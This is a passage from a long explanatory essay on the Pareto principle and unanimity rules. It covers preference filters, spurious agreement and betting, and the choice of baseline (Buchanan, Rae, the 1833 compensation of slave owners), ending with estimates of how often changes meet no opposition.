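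The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick resolved the conflict in favour of rights. In his view, people first exercise their rights as they like, and a social ranking applies only to the choices that are left. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued instead that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should reject every standard of fairness that conflicts with it. A value sceptic cannot claim it is a moral fact that Lewd's reading is his own business, so for her the paradox is no argument against the principle. But if she wants a private sphere, for herself or for everyone, unanimity alone will not protect it.

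### Leaving out meddling and malicious preferences

Sen's circle disappears if we ignore what each man wants the other to do. Lewd then cares only about reading the book himself, and Prude only about not reading it. Lewd likes "Lewd reads" best, and Prude likes no other option better, so the strong Pareto principle ranks it first. The principle ranks "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" last, which makes the ranking complete.

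Ignoring such preferences could also change the verdict on Q. Cleo's −1 means that she prefers S to Q, for whatever reason. If she would lose a garden under Q, her objection still counts. If she only resents seeing Ana and Ben do so well, and we ignore resentment, we treat her as indifferent, and Q becomes a Pareto improvement on S.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, calls excluding some preferences "laundering" them, and Chang reviews several ways of doing it. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought our moral obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person could not oblige us to help him hurt another. In Harsanyi's view, a malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered.

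The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant may want a law school to exclude black people because this would improve his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin excluded all external preferences, even kind ones. He argued that if they counted, a person's prospects would depend on how much others liked her or approved of her way of life, and this would not treat her as an equal. Harsanyi at first counted altruistic preferences but later adopted Dworkin's view.

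Dworkin described counting external preferences as "double counting". H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting, since it ignores part of what some people want. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove. Dworkin's filter also has odd results. Kaplow and Shavell imagine an opera singer who would not perform for the fee alone but does because she loves pleasing an audience. The filter would exclude her pleasure in pleasing others, which implies that she should not perform.

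Chang proposes a narrower filter. He would count moral and altruistic feelings that shape how a person wants to live, such as an environmentalist's satisfaction in recycling, but not wishes about how others should live. He counts even those wishes when everyone agrees, so he can accept the contract between Lewd and Prude. His filter matters only when preferences conflict and somebody has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. So it would not turn Q into a Pareto improvement, although it might help to justify choosing Q on other grounds.

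All these filters rest on moral premises. Harsanyi relies on goodwill, and Dworkin and Chang rely on equal concern and respect. Goodin hoped to derive a filter from the decision to combine preferences, but this works only for people who combine preferences because they regard everyone as equals. A value sceptic who turned to unanimity because each person has her own reasons cannot use that premise. Cleo's envy gives her as much of a hypothetical reason to oppose Q as the loss of her garden would.

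A sceptic who dislikes envy may still ignore it, provided she admits that this is her own preference. Or she could try to get everyone to accept a filter. Many people would give up their say in their neighbours' lives in return for being left alone. But they would have to decide whether to accept it using the preferences they actually have, including the meddling ones. Lewd and Prude would both refuse if only the book were at stake, since the filter leads to "Lewd reads" and both prefer "Prude reads".

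### Agreement that rests on a mistake

People can also agree because they have their facts wrong. Harsanyi therefore distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which she shows in her behaviour, from her true preferences, and wanted only the true ones to count. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a good state of mind for choosing.

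A value sceptic can partly agree with him. If Cleo opposes a new well because she wrongly believes the water is poisonous, she has a hypothetical reason to want the truth, and an adviser can tell her. But if she still objects, and the adviser counts her as agreeing because a better-informed Cleo would, he no longer has a reason to offer the actual Cleo. The adviser also has to decide how the better-informed Cleo would think. Baum points out that someone must choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, and that careful reflection does not always improve people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose reasoning led him to conclude that people should stop having children.

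People can all be wrong even when nobody has been careless. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an urn example, adapted here into a choice. The urn holds 99 black balls and one white ball. Ana and Ben each draw a ball in private and put it back. They must then choose together between two tickets. One pays them both if the number of white balls drawn is odd, and the other if it is even. Suppose they both drew the white ball. Each thinks the other almost certainly drew a black one, which would make the total one, so both prefer the odd ticket. Anyone who knows how the draw worked and hears both answers can infer that the total is two and the odd ticket is worthless. If Ana and Ben had heard each other's answers, they would both have switched.

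### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin's main target is what he calls spurious unanimity, in which people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He imagines a plan to build a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to help by bringing a flood of foreign goods and techniques. The rest love the old way of life but think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it if they agree. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

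A little algebra shows how two disagreements can add up to an agreement. Suppose that plan A leads to outcome c if some event happens and to outcome d if it does not, while plan B does the reverse. A person who gives the event probability p, and values the outcomes at u(c) and u(d), will find that

expected value of A − expected value of B = (2p − 1) × (u(c) − u(d)).

If someone thinks the event likely and prefers c, both factors are positive, so she prefers A. If someone else thinks it unlikely and prefers d, both factors are negative, but their product is still positive, so he also prefers A. They agree on A even though they disagree about the facts and about what they want.

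Mongin's argument against following such agreements has three premises. First, an observer who ranks one option above another should have reasons for doing so. Second, the bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason. Third, an observer who follows the Pareto principle may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them. When those reasons conflict, the observer needs a further principle to decide between them, which the third premise rules out. The observer is therefore not bound either to endorse the agreement or to reject it.

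Mongin applies the argument even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. The "cynics" want the old ways gone but regret that poor people will benefit, because they expect the poor to demand more political power as a result. The "sentimentalists" want poor people to benefit but regret losing the old ways. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it regrets, so both support the bridge.

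Mongin demands that an observer have reasons of his own for ranking the bridge first. Under the own-reasons argument, he doesn't need them, because an adviser can truthfully tell each group, the cynics and the sentimentalists, that the bridge will bring what it wants on balance.

The original story is harder for the adviser. If the bridge brings a flood of foreign goods, the people who love the old way of life will regret it. If it doesn't, the people who wanted change will get only a little convenience. So he cannot truthfully tell both groups that the bridge will do what they hope. He can only tell each group that it would be right to want the bridge if its beliefs were true.

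### A bet that both sides want

A bet shows the difficulty most clearly, because nothing changes hands except money. Ana thinks that a football team has an 80% chance of winning its next match, and Ben thinks that it has a 20% chance. Each stakes 100 euros at even odds, so that Ana wins 100 from Ben if the team wins and loses 100 to him if it does not. Suppose that both care only about the money they can expect to gain:

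- Ana expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 euros.
- Ben also expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 euros, because he gives his own side of the bet an 80% chance.

Both prefer to bet, so the bet is a Pareto improvement on not betting. Their expected gains add up to 120 euros, but the bet creates no money, and one of them must lose 100.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares a bet of this kind with an exchange of fruit. If Alice has a banana but prefers apples, and Bob has an apple but prefers bananas, both gain by swapping. An economist can describe both trades with the same equations. But Alice and Bob can both be right about what they like, whereas two bettors who put the chance of an event at 80% and 20% cannot both be right.

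They therefore add a condition to the Pareto principle. A change counts as an improvement only if everyone involved prefers it and there is at least one belief they could all hold while still preferring it. A person is involved if at least one possible result of the change matters to her. Nobody has to actually hold the shared belief.

Ana and Ben's bet fails this test. If both gave the team a probability p of winning, Ana would expect to gain 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100 euros, which is positive only if p is above one half. Ben would expect to gain 100 − 200p euros, which is positive only if p is below one half. No single p satisfies both conditions. Any pure bet fails in the same way, because one person's gains are another's losses, so under a shared belief their expected gains add up to zero and cannot all be positive. Disliking risk would only make the bet less attractive.

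People can still trade while disagreeing, as long as the trade does not depend on the disagreement. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company that would make 10 million dollars if it succeeded and lose 1 million if it failed. She gives it a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it only a 30% chance, but will put up the million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 million dollars. Agnes risks nothing, so she gains from any chance of success. Both would want the deal even if Agnes shared Barry's belief, so it passes the test.

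The test has a loophole, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose someone adds a clause to the football bet, promising Ana and Ben a million euros each if the ball turns to gold during the match. Neither thinks this could happen, so the clause makes no difference to them. But the bet now passes the test, because both would want it if they both thought the ball was likely to turn to gold. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014) propose instead that everyone must prefer the change under every person's actual belief. The football bet fails this condition with or without the golden ball, because on Ana's belief Ben expects to lose 60 euros. Agnes and Barry's deal still passes. Applying this condition requires knowing what people really believe, whereas the original test requires knowing only how they value the possible results. Gilboa and Samuelson,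 in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, add that the original test may be too narrow when people do not reason with precise probabilities.

A value sceptic can accept the test without a moral premise. Whatever an adviser believes about the match, he cannot sincerely tell both Ana and Ben that they should expect to gain. An AI system acting for several principals with different beliefs would be in the same position. But even if a change passes the test, the adviser may not be able to recommend it to everyone. If he thought that Agnes's company had a 5% chance, he would have to warn Barry off.

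The obvious reply is that overriding Ana and Ben's agreement would be paternalistic, since they are adults who know that they disagree and both want to bet. Gilboa and colleagues reject the view that people should be sovereign over their beliefs as well as their tastes. People ask experts about probabilities and criticise each other for wishful thinking, but nobody needs an expert to tell her whether she likes bananas. A value sceptic can accept this difference between beliefs and tastes without accepting that it justifies stopping the bet. At least one of the two is mistaken about the team's chances, but it does not follow that anyone ought to protect people from their mistakes.

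The charge of paternalism is strong against a ban on betting but much weaker against the test. A bet that fails the test doesn't count as an improvement over not betting, but it doesn't count as worse either. Forbidding it would require another rule, such as the veto rule. A bet made for entertainment can also pass the test. If Ana and Ben would each pay 5 euros for the excitement, both gain at a shared belief of 50%, so the bet passes.

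Gilboa and colleagues present their work as theoretical, but they suggest that lawmakers might reasonably limit financial trades that come close to pure betting. They find the case strongest for institutions that manage other people's money. If a pension fund gambles on an optimistic forecast, it cannot defend itself by citing its savers' right to their own beliefs, because the forecast was the fund's own.

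## Choosing the baseline against which changes are judged

Ana and Ben's bet was a Pareto improvement over not betting. Once they have placed it, the bet becomes the baseline. Under the veto rule, Ben could have prevented the bet by himself, but if he loses his nerve the next day and wants to call it off, he needs Ana's permission.

A change is a Pareto improvement only relative to the option it replaces. Of the four options that Ana, Ben and Cleo faced, R is a Pareto improvement on S. But if P is already in place, Ana opposes a move to R, and if Q is in place, Ana and Ben both do, even though everyone's preferences are the same in each case. The Pareto principle ranks R above S whichever is in place, so it doesn't need a baseline, but the veto rule does. That rule lets anyone who gains from the baseline keep it. With P in place, Ana can block the move to R indefinitely, although Ben and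 Cleo both prefer R.

### One field and five baselines

Suppose Ana and Ben farm a field that yields 100 sacks of grain a year. Ana takes 90 and Ben takes 10, and each cares only about their own sacks. Someone proposes that they take 50 each. Whether this proposal passes the Pareto test depends on the baseline we compare it with.

| Baseline | Ana | Ben | Proposal of 50 each | Divisions of 100 that neither would veto |
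|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 90 | 10 | Ana vetoes it | 90/10 only |
| What happens if nobody acts | 45 | 5 | passes | Ana gets 45 to 95 |
| Equal division | 50 | 50 | already in place | 50/50 only |
| Open conflict | 30 | 30 | passes | Ana gets 30 to 70 |
| Holdings purged of past force | 60 | 40 | Ana vetoes it | 60/40 only |

In the second row, the field's flood wall is crumbling. It would take an hour to mend, but the harvest will halve if nobody mends it. In the fourth row, Ana and Ben fight over the field, trample much of the crop and end up with 30 sacks each. In the last row, Ana's grandfather drove Ben's grandfather off part of the field at gunpoint, and the families had divided the grain 60/40 before that.

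Three of these baselines divide all 100 sacks, so any other division leaves someone with less, and that person would veto it. The other two waste grain, so there are other divisions that both Ana and Ben would accept. Ana can keep her present 90 sacks if we start from the status quo, but if we start from open conflict, Ben can veto that division because he would get 30 sacks by fighting. The conflict outcome also depends on who is stronger. If Ana could win and end up with 55 sacks to Ben's 5, she would veto an equal split from that baseline too.

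### What each baseline takes for granted

In the chapter *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), James Buchanan defines the status quo as the whole set of existing rules and institutions, including the rules by which people's claims can change, and not just who has what. He says that describing it is an empirical task, but not an easy one. Suppose the village has a council that can reassign land by majority vote. Then either Ana has a right to her 90 sacks, or she has them only until the council votes otherwise. Buchanan held that a person whose property some outside power can take does not own it "in any basic constitutional sense". People who gain from existing rules will naturally describe their own claims as the basic ones.

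If the baseline is what would happen if nobody acted, somebody must forecast it, after first deciding what counts as not acting. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, interprets Wicksell's plan for taxation as requiring unanimity to continue public spending as well as to increase it. One determined opponent could then close an existing school, whereas with the status quo as the baseline, one determined supporter could keep it open. The American politician John C. Calhoun also wanted a veto over existing policies. On Rae's reading, he needed a doctrine that would protect South Carolina from new federal policies and also let it escape the existing tariff. This baseline favors whoever would lose least if existing arrangements lapsed. People would also have to decide what "lapse" means for each new proposal. For a proposal to build a superintelligent AI, it might mean a world without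 one.

Equal division is easy to describe once we specify what to divide and among whom. Health and talent are harder to share out than sacks. This baseline favours everyone who now has less than an equal share, so Ben has a hypothetical reason to propose it and Ana has one to refuse it.

Setting a baseline that removes the effects of past force from people's holdings takes more research. We can define force without a moral judgement, such as violence or the threat of it, and a historian can find out who used it. But we also have to choose a starting date, since Ben's family may have seized its 40 sacks' worth of land from somebody else. Then we have to guess what would have happened in the two generations since if nobody had used force. This baseline benefits descendants of victims, especially those whose ancestors kept records.

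A value sceptic can define all five baselines without saying that any of them is fair, but the definitions don't give her a reason to let people veto changes from any of them. The own-reasons argument does favour one baseline, which is what would happen if someone refused. An adviser who recommends a 50/50 split to Ana has to compare it with what she would get by refusing. If she would keep her 90 sacks, he can't give her a reason to accept. If refusing would start a fight that left her with 30, he can honestly recommend the equal split. Nobody has to choose this baseline on moral grounds, because what would follow a refusal is a matter of fact. But it favours anyone who can make others worse off for refusing.

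### Buchanan's starting point

Buchanan gave the best-known defence of letting holders of existing rights block reform. "We start from here," he wrote. He denied that this was praise for the status quo, and said that almost everyone would privately prefer some other arrangement. Brennan and Brooks (2012), in *Buchanan on Freedom*, report that he himself disliked inherited wealth and supported estate duties high enough to confiscate most of it.

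Buchanan's main argument against changing people's rights without their agreement is to ask "who is to do the imposing?" A majority, a court or a philosopher with a theory of justice would each need the authority to do it, and he could find no source of authority except agreement. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that a reformer who follows Buchanan has to treat each proposal as a guess that other people will accept it, and be ready to compensate those who would otherwise lose.

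Buchanan also gave an account of how people came to have rights. In *Constitutional Contract*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he imagines people living without law. Each divides his effort between producing goods, stealing other people's and guarding his own. Eventually nobody can do better by changing only his own behaviour, and Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution. People have no rights at this stage, and each has only what he can hold on to. Everyone would gain if they all put less effort into attack and defence, so they agree to disarm, and rights begin with that agreement.

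In his numerical example, A has 10 units of goods in the natural distribution and B has 2. Disarmament saves each of them 5 units, so A moves to 15 and B to 7, and A keeps his lead of 8.

People who are good at fighting and stealing do best from this starting point. Buchanan shows that a first agreement letting everybody keep what he produces need not be an improvement for all. If B is a poor farmer but a skilled thief, he may live better by stealing from A than he would on his own crops, and then he will respect A's property only if A first hands over some of it. Buchanan concluded that nothing guarantees such a first agreement. Unanimity therefore need not lead to ordinary property rights without further assumptions.

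The two baselines meet when Buchanan explains how reform can happen. Suppose that years later B has grown stronger, and A thinks that a return to conflict would leave them with 6 each. A may then agree to move from 15 and 7 to 13 and 9, in the hope that B will respect the new terms. If A compares 13 with the 15 he has today, he loses. But suppose he thinks there is a probability *q* that the present arrangement will collapse into conflict unless he gives way, and that he cares only about the quantity he can expect. Keeping the present terms is then worth

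15 × (1 − *q*) + 6 × *q* = 15 − 9*q*,

which is less than 13 if *q* is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. B prefers the new terms whatever the probability. So a transfer that looks like a plain loss to A is a Pareto improvement on what both of them expect otherwise.

If A trusts the government to enforce his claims, *q* is close to zero and he has no reason to move. Buchanan concedes that people who control the government may think their position invulnerable, and that a government with enough determination can maintain "almost any set of rights". He expects such regimes to become harder to enforce and to risk disorder or revolution. That may be true in the long run, but it means that A gives ground because he is in danger of losing more.

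### Doing nothing is also a decision

Before *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock had argued for unanimity from the standpoint of a single citizen. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), considers the losses a citizen expects when other people make collective decisions he dislikes. These losses are smallest if nobody can act without his consent. They concluded that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching agreement took no time or effort.

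The British political philosopher Brian Barry criticised their reasoning in *Political Argument* (1965), arguing that a citizen can lose as much from state inaction as from state action, and that a rule protecting him from unwanted action also exposes him to unwanted inaction. Rae developed this criticism ten years later, quoting the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". In Rae's example, a man under this rule can keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while a neighbour's sick child goes hungry.

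Buchanan and Tullock thought they had dealt with harmful inaction. In their example, smoke from a factory chimney spoils the neighbours' air. If the harm is real, they wrote, the neighbours can pay taxes to compensate the firm for fitting a device that removes the smoke, and everyone will agree to this. If no such scheme is possible, even ignoring the cost of organising it, they considered the harm "only apparent". Rae calls this argument analytically incorrect and refers readers to Barry for this and other criticisms.

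One problem with Buchanan and Tullock's test is that its result can depend on how much money people have. Suppose the neighbours would accept the smoke for no less than £50 a week, and a filter costs the firm £30 a week. If the baseline is clean air, the firm has to buy the neighbours' consent or fit the filter, and the filter is cheaper. If the baseline is smoke, the neighbours have to pay for the filter. If they are poor and can raise only £20 a week, they will go on breathing smoke, and by the test it does them no real harm. The baseline therefore determines who pays, and when people are poor it can also determine whether the smoke continues.

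Rae concludes that it is impossible to give everyone a right of consent. The law either lets the factory emit smoke or bans it. If the neighbours never agreed to the smoke and the owner would never agree to a ban, somebody has to live under a policy he did not accept. Requiring unanimity to change the law only ensures that this person is the one who dislikes the existing law.

Most people also never consented to the existing law. Rae quotes the radical philosopher William Godwin, who asked in the 1790s whether he was bound by a contract "into which my father entered before I was born". Buchanan largely agreed. He accepted that no founding contract may ever have existed, that governments and individuals may have broken its terms many times, and that children inherit no strong duty to honour their parents' promises. He proposed evaluating the status quo *as if* it were a contract, by asking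 whether people could expect to do better if everyone renegotiated it. But even if a large majority could expect to do better, he still required the few whom the status quo favoured to agree before anything changed.

### Replies to the critics

Tullock replied to Rae in the same journal, in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). He cited research on transfers that rich people would themselves support, for example because they dislike seeing others in poverty. If Ana would rather give Ben 10 of her sacks than watch him go hungry, moving from 90/10 to 80/20 is a Pareto improvement even with the status quo as the baseline. If she is indifferent to his hunger, this argument does not help him. Tullock also noted that most redistribution in modern welfare states is between members of the middle class, with only modest sums going from the rich to the poor, so majority rule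 may not help Ben either.

In a more recent reply, Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two complaints. The first is that a unanimity rule treats options unequally. They illustrate this with five voters who need a two-thirds majority to make a change. If three want the change and two don't, the status quo stays, and it also stays if all five reverse their preferences. The second is that the rule treats people unequally, because those who happen to like the status quo have more power than those who don't. Munger and Vanberg take both complaints seriously, but they reply that anyone who rejects the status quo as a starting point needs a "measuring stick" for judging which arrangements are legitimate. Buchanan had doubted that any existed apart from agreement.

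A value sceptic will share that doubt, and the reply is strong against critics who say justice requires some other baseline. But Buchanan also needed a standard, because he had to explain why leaving the status quo should require agreement when arriving there did not. Viktor Vanberg's *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose* (2026) quotes his answer, the "normative premise that individuals are the ultimate sovereigns" in matters of social organisation. A sceptic may like this premise, but she can't treat it as a fact. It also doesn't obviously favour Ana, because Ben is a sovereign individual too and has never agreed to 10 sacks.

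In letters exchanged with the economist Warren Samuels and published in 1975, Buchanan said that he defended the status quo because he was unwilling to discuss changes other than contractual ones. He thought social scientists had no business trying to "impose our private values as criteria for social change". This explains why he would not recommend taking sacks from Ana, but it gives Ben no reason to wait for her consent. Munger and Vanberg mention a milder reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not always necessary to make a change legitimate. On that reading, he gives up the veto rule, and the conflict with Rae largely disappears.

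Buchanan, writing with the economist Geoffrey Brennan, gave a better reason for someone in Ben's position. Rules help people predict what others will do, but not if the rules keep changing. Even Ben needs to know whose grain he will be harvesting next year. But this is a reason for stable rules of any kind, including a rule that lets a majority amend the constitution after two elections, and it matters less to Ben than to Ana because he has less to plan with.

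### Paying slave owners in 1833

When Parliament ended slavery in most of Britain's colonies with the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, it measured slave owners' losses from a baseline in which they owned other people. The Act's full title called them "the persons hitherto entitled to the services of such slaves". Parliament granted them £20 million after their representatives objected to the government's first proposal, a loan of £15 million. The roughly 800,000 people freed when the Act took effect in August 1834 received no money, and most of them had to go on working for their former owners as largely unpaid "apprentices" until 1838.

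The Act needed majorities in both houses of Parliament and the king's assent, but no individual owner, taxpayer or enslaved person could veto it. Under the veto rule, with slavery as the baseline, every owner would have had a veto. The grant came to about £25 for each enslaved person, less than half the market value officials had estimated. Apprenticeship made up part of the difference, but some owners would surely have held out for more. Any taxpayer who cared more about his money than about ending slavery could also have blocked the grant. So the Act was probably not a Pareto improvement, even from the baseline that suited the owners best.

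Parliament did not ask the enslaved, but counting their preferences would not have solved the whole problem. If slavery remains the baseline, they gain only the power to block changes that would make their lives worse. They cannot free themselves, because each owner still has a veto.

The verdict reverses if we count the enslaved and start from freedom. Slavery is then the proposed change, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The owners have no claim to compensation, because they lose nothing they had in the baseline. Apprenticeship needs each apprentice's consent. The £20 million becomes a gift from taxpayers to planters, and any taxpayer may refuse to contribute. Because the enslaved have been living far below the baseline, anyone who wants to bring them up to it has to pay them, not the owners.

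Gordon (2006), in *The Pareto Criterion and Ethics*, lists slavery among the regimes that can count as Pareto-optimal. This is true if nobody can or will pay the owners enough to accept abolition. If someone will, as many British abolitionists reluctantly did, abolition may be a Pareto improvement. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, reports the argument that the payment spared Britain a conflict like the American Civil War. He finds it troubling to reward people for oppressing others, and notes that the money is still a source of inherited wealth in Britain, but thinks the deal might have been the least bad option.

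An abolitionist could accept that judgement without accepting the veto rule. If the owners had enough friends in Parliament to delay abolition for years, he had a reason to pay them, just as a family has a reason to pay a ransom without accepting that the kidnapper is entitled to it.

Buchanan discussed slavery, but never what his rule implied for abolition. He thought that if some people were strong enough to kill others, the weak might accept slavery in return for their lives and a little more than subsistence, and that this "slave contract" would define rights as any other contract would. He did not think this made slavery fair. But as Meadowcroft argues, if the contract gives owners rights, and changing rights requires the consent of everyone who holds them, then owners can veto abolition. Buchanan let reformers ignore "unreasonable" objectors, but he meant people who block a change that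 doesn't affect their own rights, and abolition would affect owners' rights. Uncertainty about their future positions can help people agree on rules, but it could not have won planters over, because no planter expected to become a slave.

The philosopher David Gauthier objected that enslaved people would walk away if someone removed their chains and dismissed the guards. Buchanan replied in 1988 that a person is coerced only in comparison with some feasible alternative: "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" He held to this even if capture by the master was the only reason the slave could not live independently. Gauthier compares slavery with a world in which the master no longer uses force, while Buchanan compares it with one in which the master is still present and armed. Both comparisons are accurate, and we could not learn from further observation of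 masters and slaves which comparison should decide who gets a veto.

Meadowcroft's remedy is a right of exit, which lets anyone leave an arrangement he finds intolerable. He thinks Buchanan could have adopted this right without giving up his individualism. But Buchanan refused to assume any right before people had agreed to it, because he thought this would impose an outside value on them. A value sceptic who wants everyone to have a right of exit can say so and work for it, but she has to add it to the unanimity rule herself, since slave owners would have vetoed it.

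## Looking for changes that nobody opposes

People who decide by unanimity alone may find few changes they can make, since under that rule a single slave owner could have vetoed abolition. The number of possible changes depends mostly on how many people's preferences count and how closely those preferences agree.

### If people tossed coins

Suppose each person tosses a fair coin for each option to decide whether she prefers it to the baseline. With *n* people, the chance that all of them prefer a given option is 1/2ⁿ, so 1,000 options contain 1,000/2ⁿ unanimous improvements on average. For ten people this is about one, and they have a 62% chance of finding at least one. For 20 people it is about 0.001, and they would have to look through about a million options to expect to find one.

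Real proposals often have far more support than a coin toss would give them, but in a very large group even overwhelming support is not enough. Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people, all of whom a world-scale AI might have to satisfy, has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to some plan. We should then expect eight objectors. The chance that there are none is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^8,000,000,000 ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003,

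or about 0.03%, where e is roughly 2.718. For an even chance that nobody objects, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

Under the strong Pareto principle, people who don't care about a change don't block it, which makes unanimity easier to reach. Almost nobody on Earth cares where a village in Peru puts its bus stop. If only ten people do, the chance of finding a location that nobody opposes depends on those ten people, not on all 8 billion. Similarly, two people can often find a trade that suits them both and that nobody opposes, because hardly anyone else cares about it.

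### Options that no other option beats

People can also use the weak Pareto principle to shorten a list of options, by striking out any option to which everyone prefers the same alternative. Suppose there are 100 options and each person ranks them in a random order without ties.

With two people, we can go through the options in Ana's order, starting with her favourite. An option survives if Ben prefers it to every option that Ana ranks higher. Ana's favourite always survives. Her second choice survives if Ben prefers it to her first, which has a chance of 1/2. Her *k*th choice survives if Ben likes it best of her top *k*, which has a chance of 1/*k*. The expected number of survivors is therefore

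1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2.

If Cleo joins them, Ana's *k*th choice survives unless one of the options she ranks higher beats it for both Ben and Cleo. We already know that if only Ben and Cleo were choosing among Ana's top *k* options, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* would survive. Each of the *k* options is equally likely to survive, so the chance that Ana's *k*th choice does is that sum divided by *k*. Adding up these chances for every *k* from 1 to 100 gives an average of about 14.3 surviving options.

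With ten people, the chance that all ten prefer a particular rival to a given option is 1/1,024. Each option has 99 rivals, so the chance that everyone prefers at least one of them to it is no more than 99/1,024, or 9.7%. On average, then, at least 90 of the 100 options have no rival that everyone prefers.

| People | Expected unanimous improvements among 1,000 options | Expected survivors among 100 options |
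|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 125 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 0.98 | at least 90.3 |
| 20 | 0.001 | at least 99.99 |

Two people can rule out most of a random list of options this way, but ten people can rule out hardly any. Because the Pareto ranking is incomplete, the ten must still choose among 90 or more options by some other method.

### Shared interests and organised opposition

Preferences are rarely independent. If 20 people belong to four families whose members always agree, whether everyone favors an option depends on four coin tosses instead of 20, and the expected number of improvements among 1,000 options rises from 0.001 to 62.5.

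People also tend to agree because some options are better for almost everyone. Suppose that each of the 20 people has a 95% chance of preferring any of 100 good options, and a 45% chance of preferring any of the other 900. The average level of support is still 50%, as it was with the coins. But the chance that all 20 prefer a particular good option is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so they can expect about 36 unanimous improvements. The expected number falls as the group grows, and with 200 people and the same percentages it is about 0.004.

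Conflicting interests make unopposed changes harder to find. If a landlord and a tenant disagree only about the rent, no change in the rent suits both, however many figures they consider. One person who objects to nearly everything has almost the same effect. If ten people each toss a coin to decide whether to oppose a change, about one option in 1,000 can be expected to meet no opposition. If one of the ten instead opposes 99% of all changes, the expected number falls to 0.02. Anyone who wants to stop a change therefore need only persuade or pay one person to object.

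Moral disagreement can block changes just as a conflict over money can. Tuzet describes this kind of deadlock in *Preferences, Self-Regarding and Other-Regarding*. Drinkers would object to a ban on alcohol, and people who think drinking immoral would object to lifting one, so whichever law is in force is Pareto-optimal. Tuzet proposes ignoring preferences about other people's conduct unless that conduct does harm, but this filter relies on a moral premise, as Harsanyi's and Dworkin's do.

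### Policies that paid for themselves

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) provide evidence of how common such changes are in practice. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, they reviewed 133 policy changes that American governments made over about half a century. They divided what recipients would have been willing to pay for each policy by its net cost to the government, including its later effects on taxes and spending. A policy pays for itself if the recipients value it and the government gets all its money back.

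Four expansions of public health insurance for children did especially well. For each dollar spent, the government eventually got back $1.78 on average, because the children grew up to pay more tax and need less public support. Three of the four repaid their cost.

Of the 133 changes, 27 were welfare reform experiments that involved more than 100,000 families. They were inconclusive because most of them both offered help finding work and cut the benefits of people who broke the rules, and nobody had measured whether participants gained or lost overall. Of the other 106 policies, 17 paid for themselves according to the central estimates. Most of these invested in children's health and education or helped people through college. The estimates are often very uncertain, and only five of the 17 paid for themselves across the whole 95% confidence interval.

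So about one policy in six paid for itself, far more than we would expect from coin tosses. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser call spending on such a policy a Pareto improvement, but they attach conditions in their footnotes. If the government raised taxes to start the programme, some of the people who paid them were worse off, since the money came back years later and not necessarily to them. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser reply that the government could have borrowed against the future returns, which means that a Pareto improvement was available but did not necessarily take place.

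They also add up what all the recipients would pay, so a large gain to one person can hide a loss to another. They assume that every recipient values the policy, which is reasonable when it only gives people more choices. And they leave out what people would pay for others to receive money, or not to receive it. The calculation therefore excludes a voter's dislike of public insurance for poor children, although under the own-reasons argument an adviser would need to offer that voter a reason too.

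### Tax reforms that leave nobody poorer

In *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023) worked out how to tell whether a tax system can be improved in a way that suits everyone, without checking past policies one by one. Suppose the government raises the tax rate in a narrow bracket around some income, so that everyone above the bracket pays $1 more. Let *R* be the extra revenue per head of the whole population, after people have adjusted how much they work.

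If *R* is below zero, the tax is so high that cutting it would raise revenue, and everybody can gain from a cut. If *R* is above 1, the government can raise the tax and hand more than $1 back to every person, including those who pay the extra dollar.

A less obvious improvement exists whenever *R* is larger at a higher income than at a lower one. Suppose *R* is 0.30 at an income of $5,000 and 0.40 at $8,000. The government can cut the rate around $5,000, so that everyone above that level pays $1 less, and raise it around $8,000, so that everyone above that level pays $1 more. People who earn between the two amounts gain a dollar, and everyone else pays what they paid before. The cut costs 30 cents per head and the increase brings in 40 cents, so the government has 10 cents per head left over.

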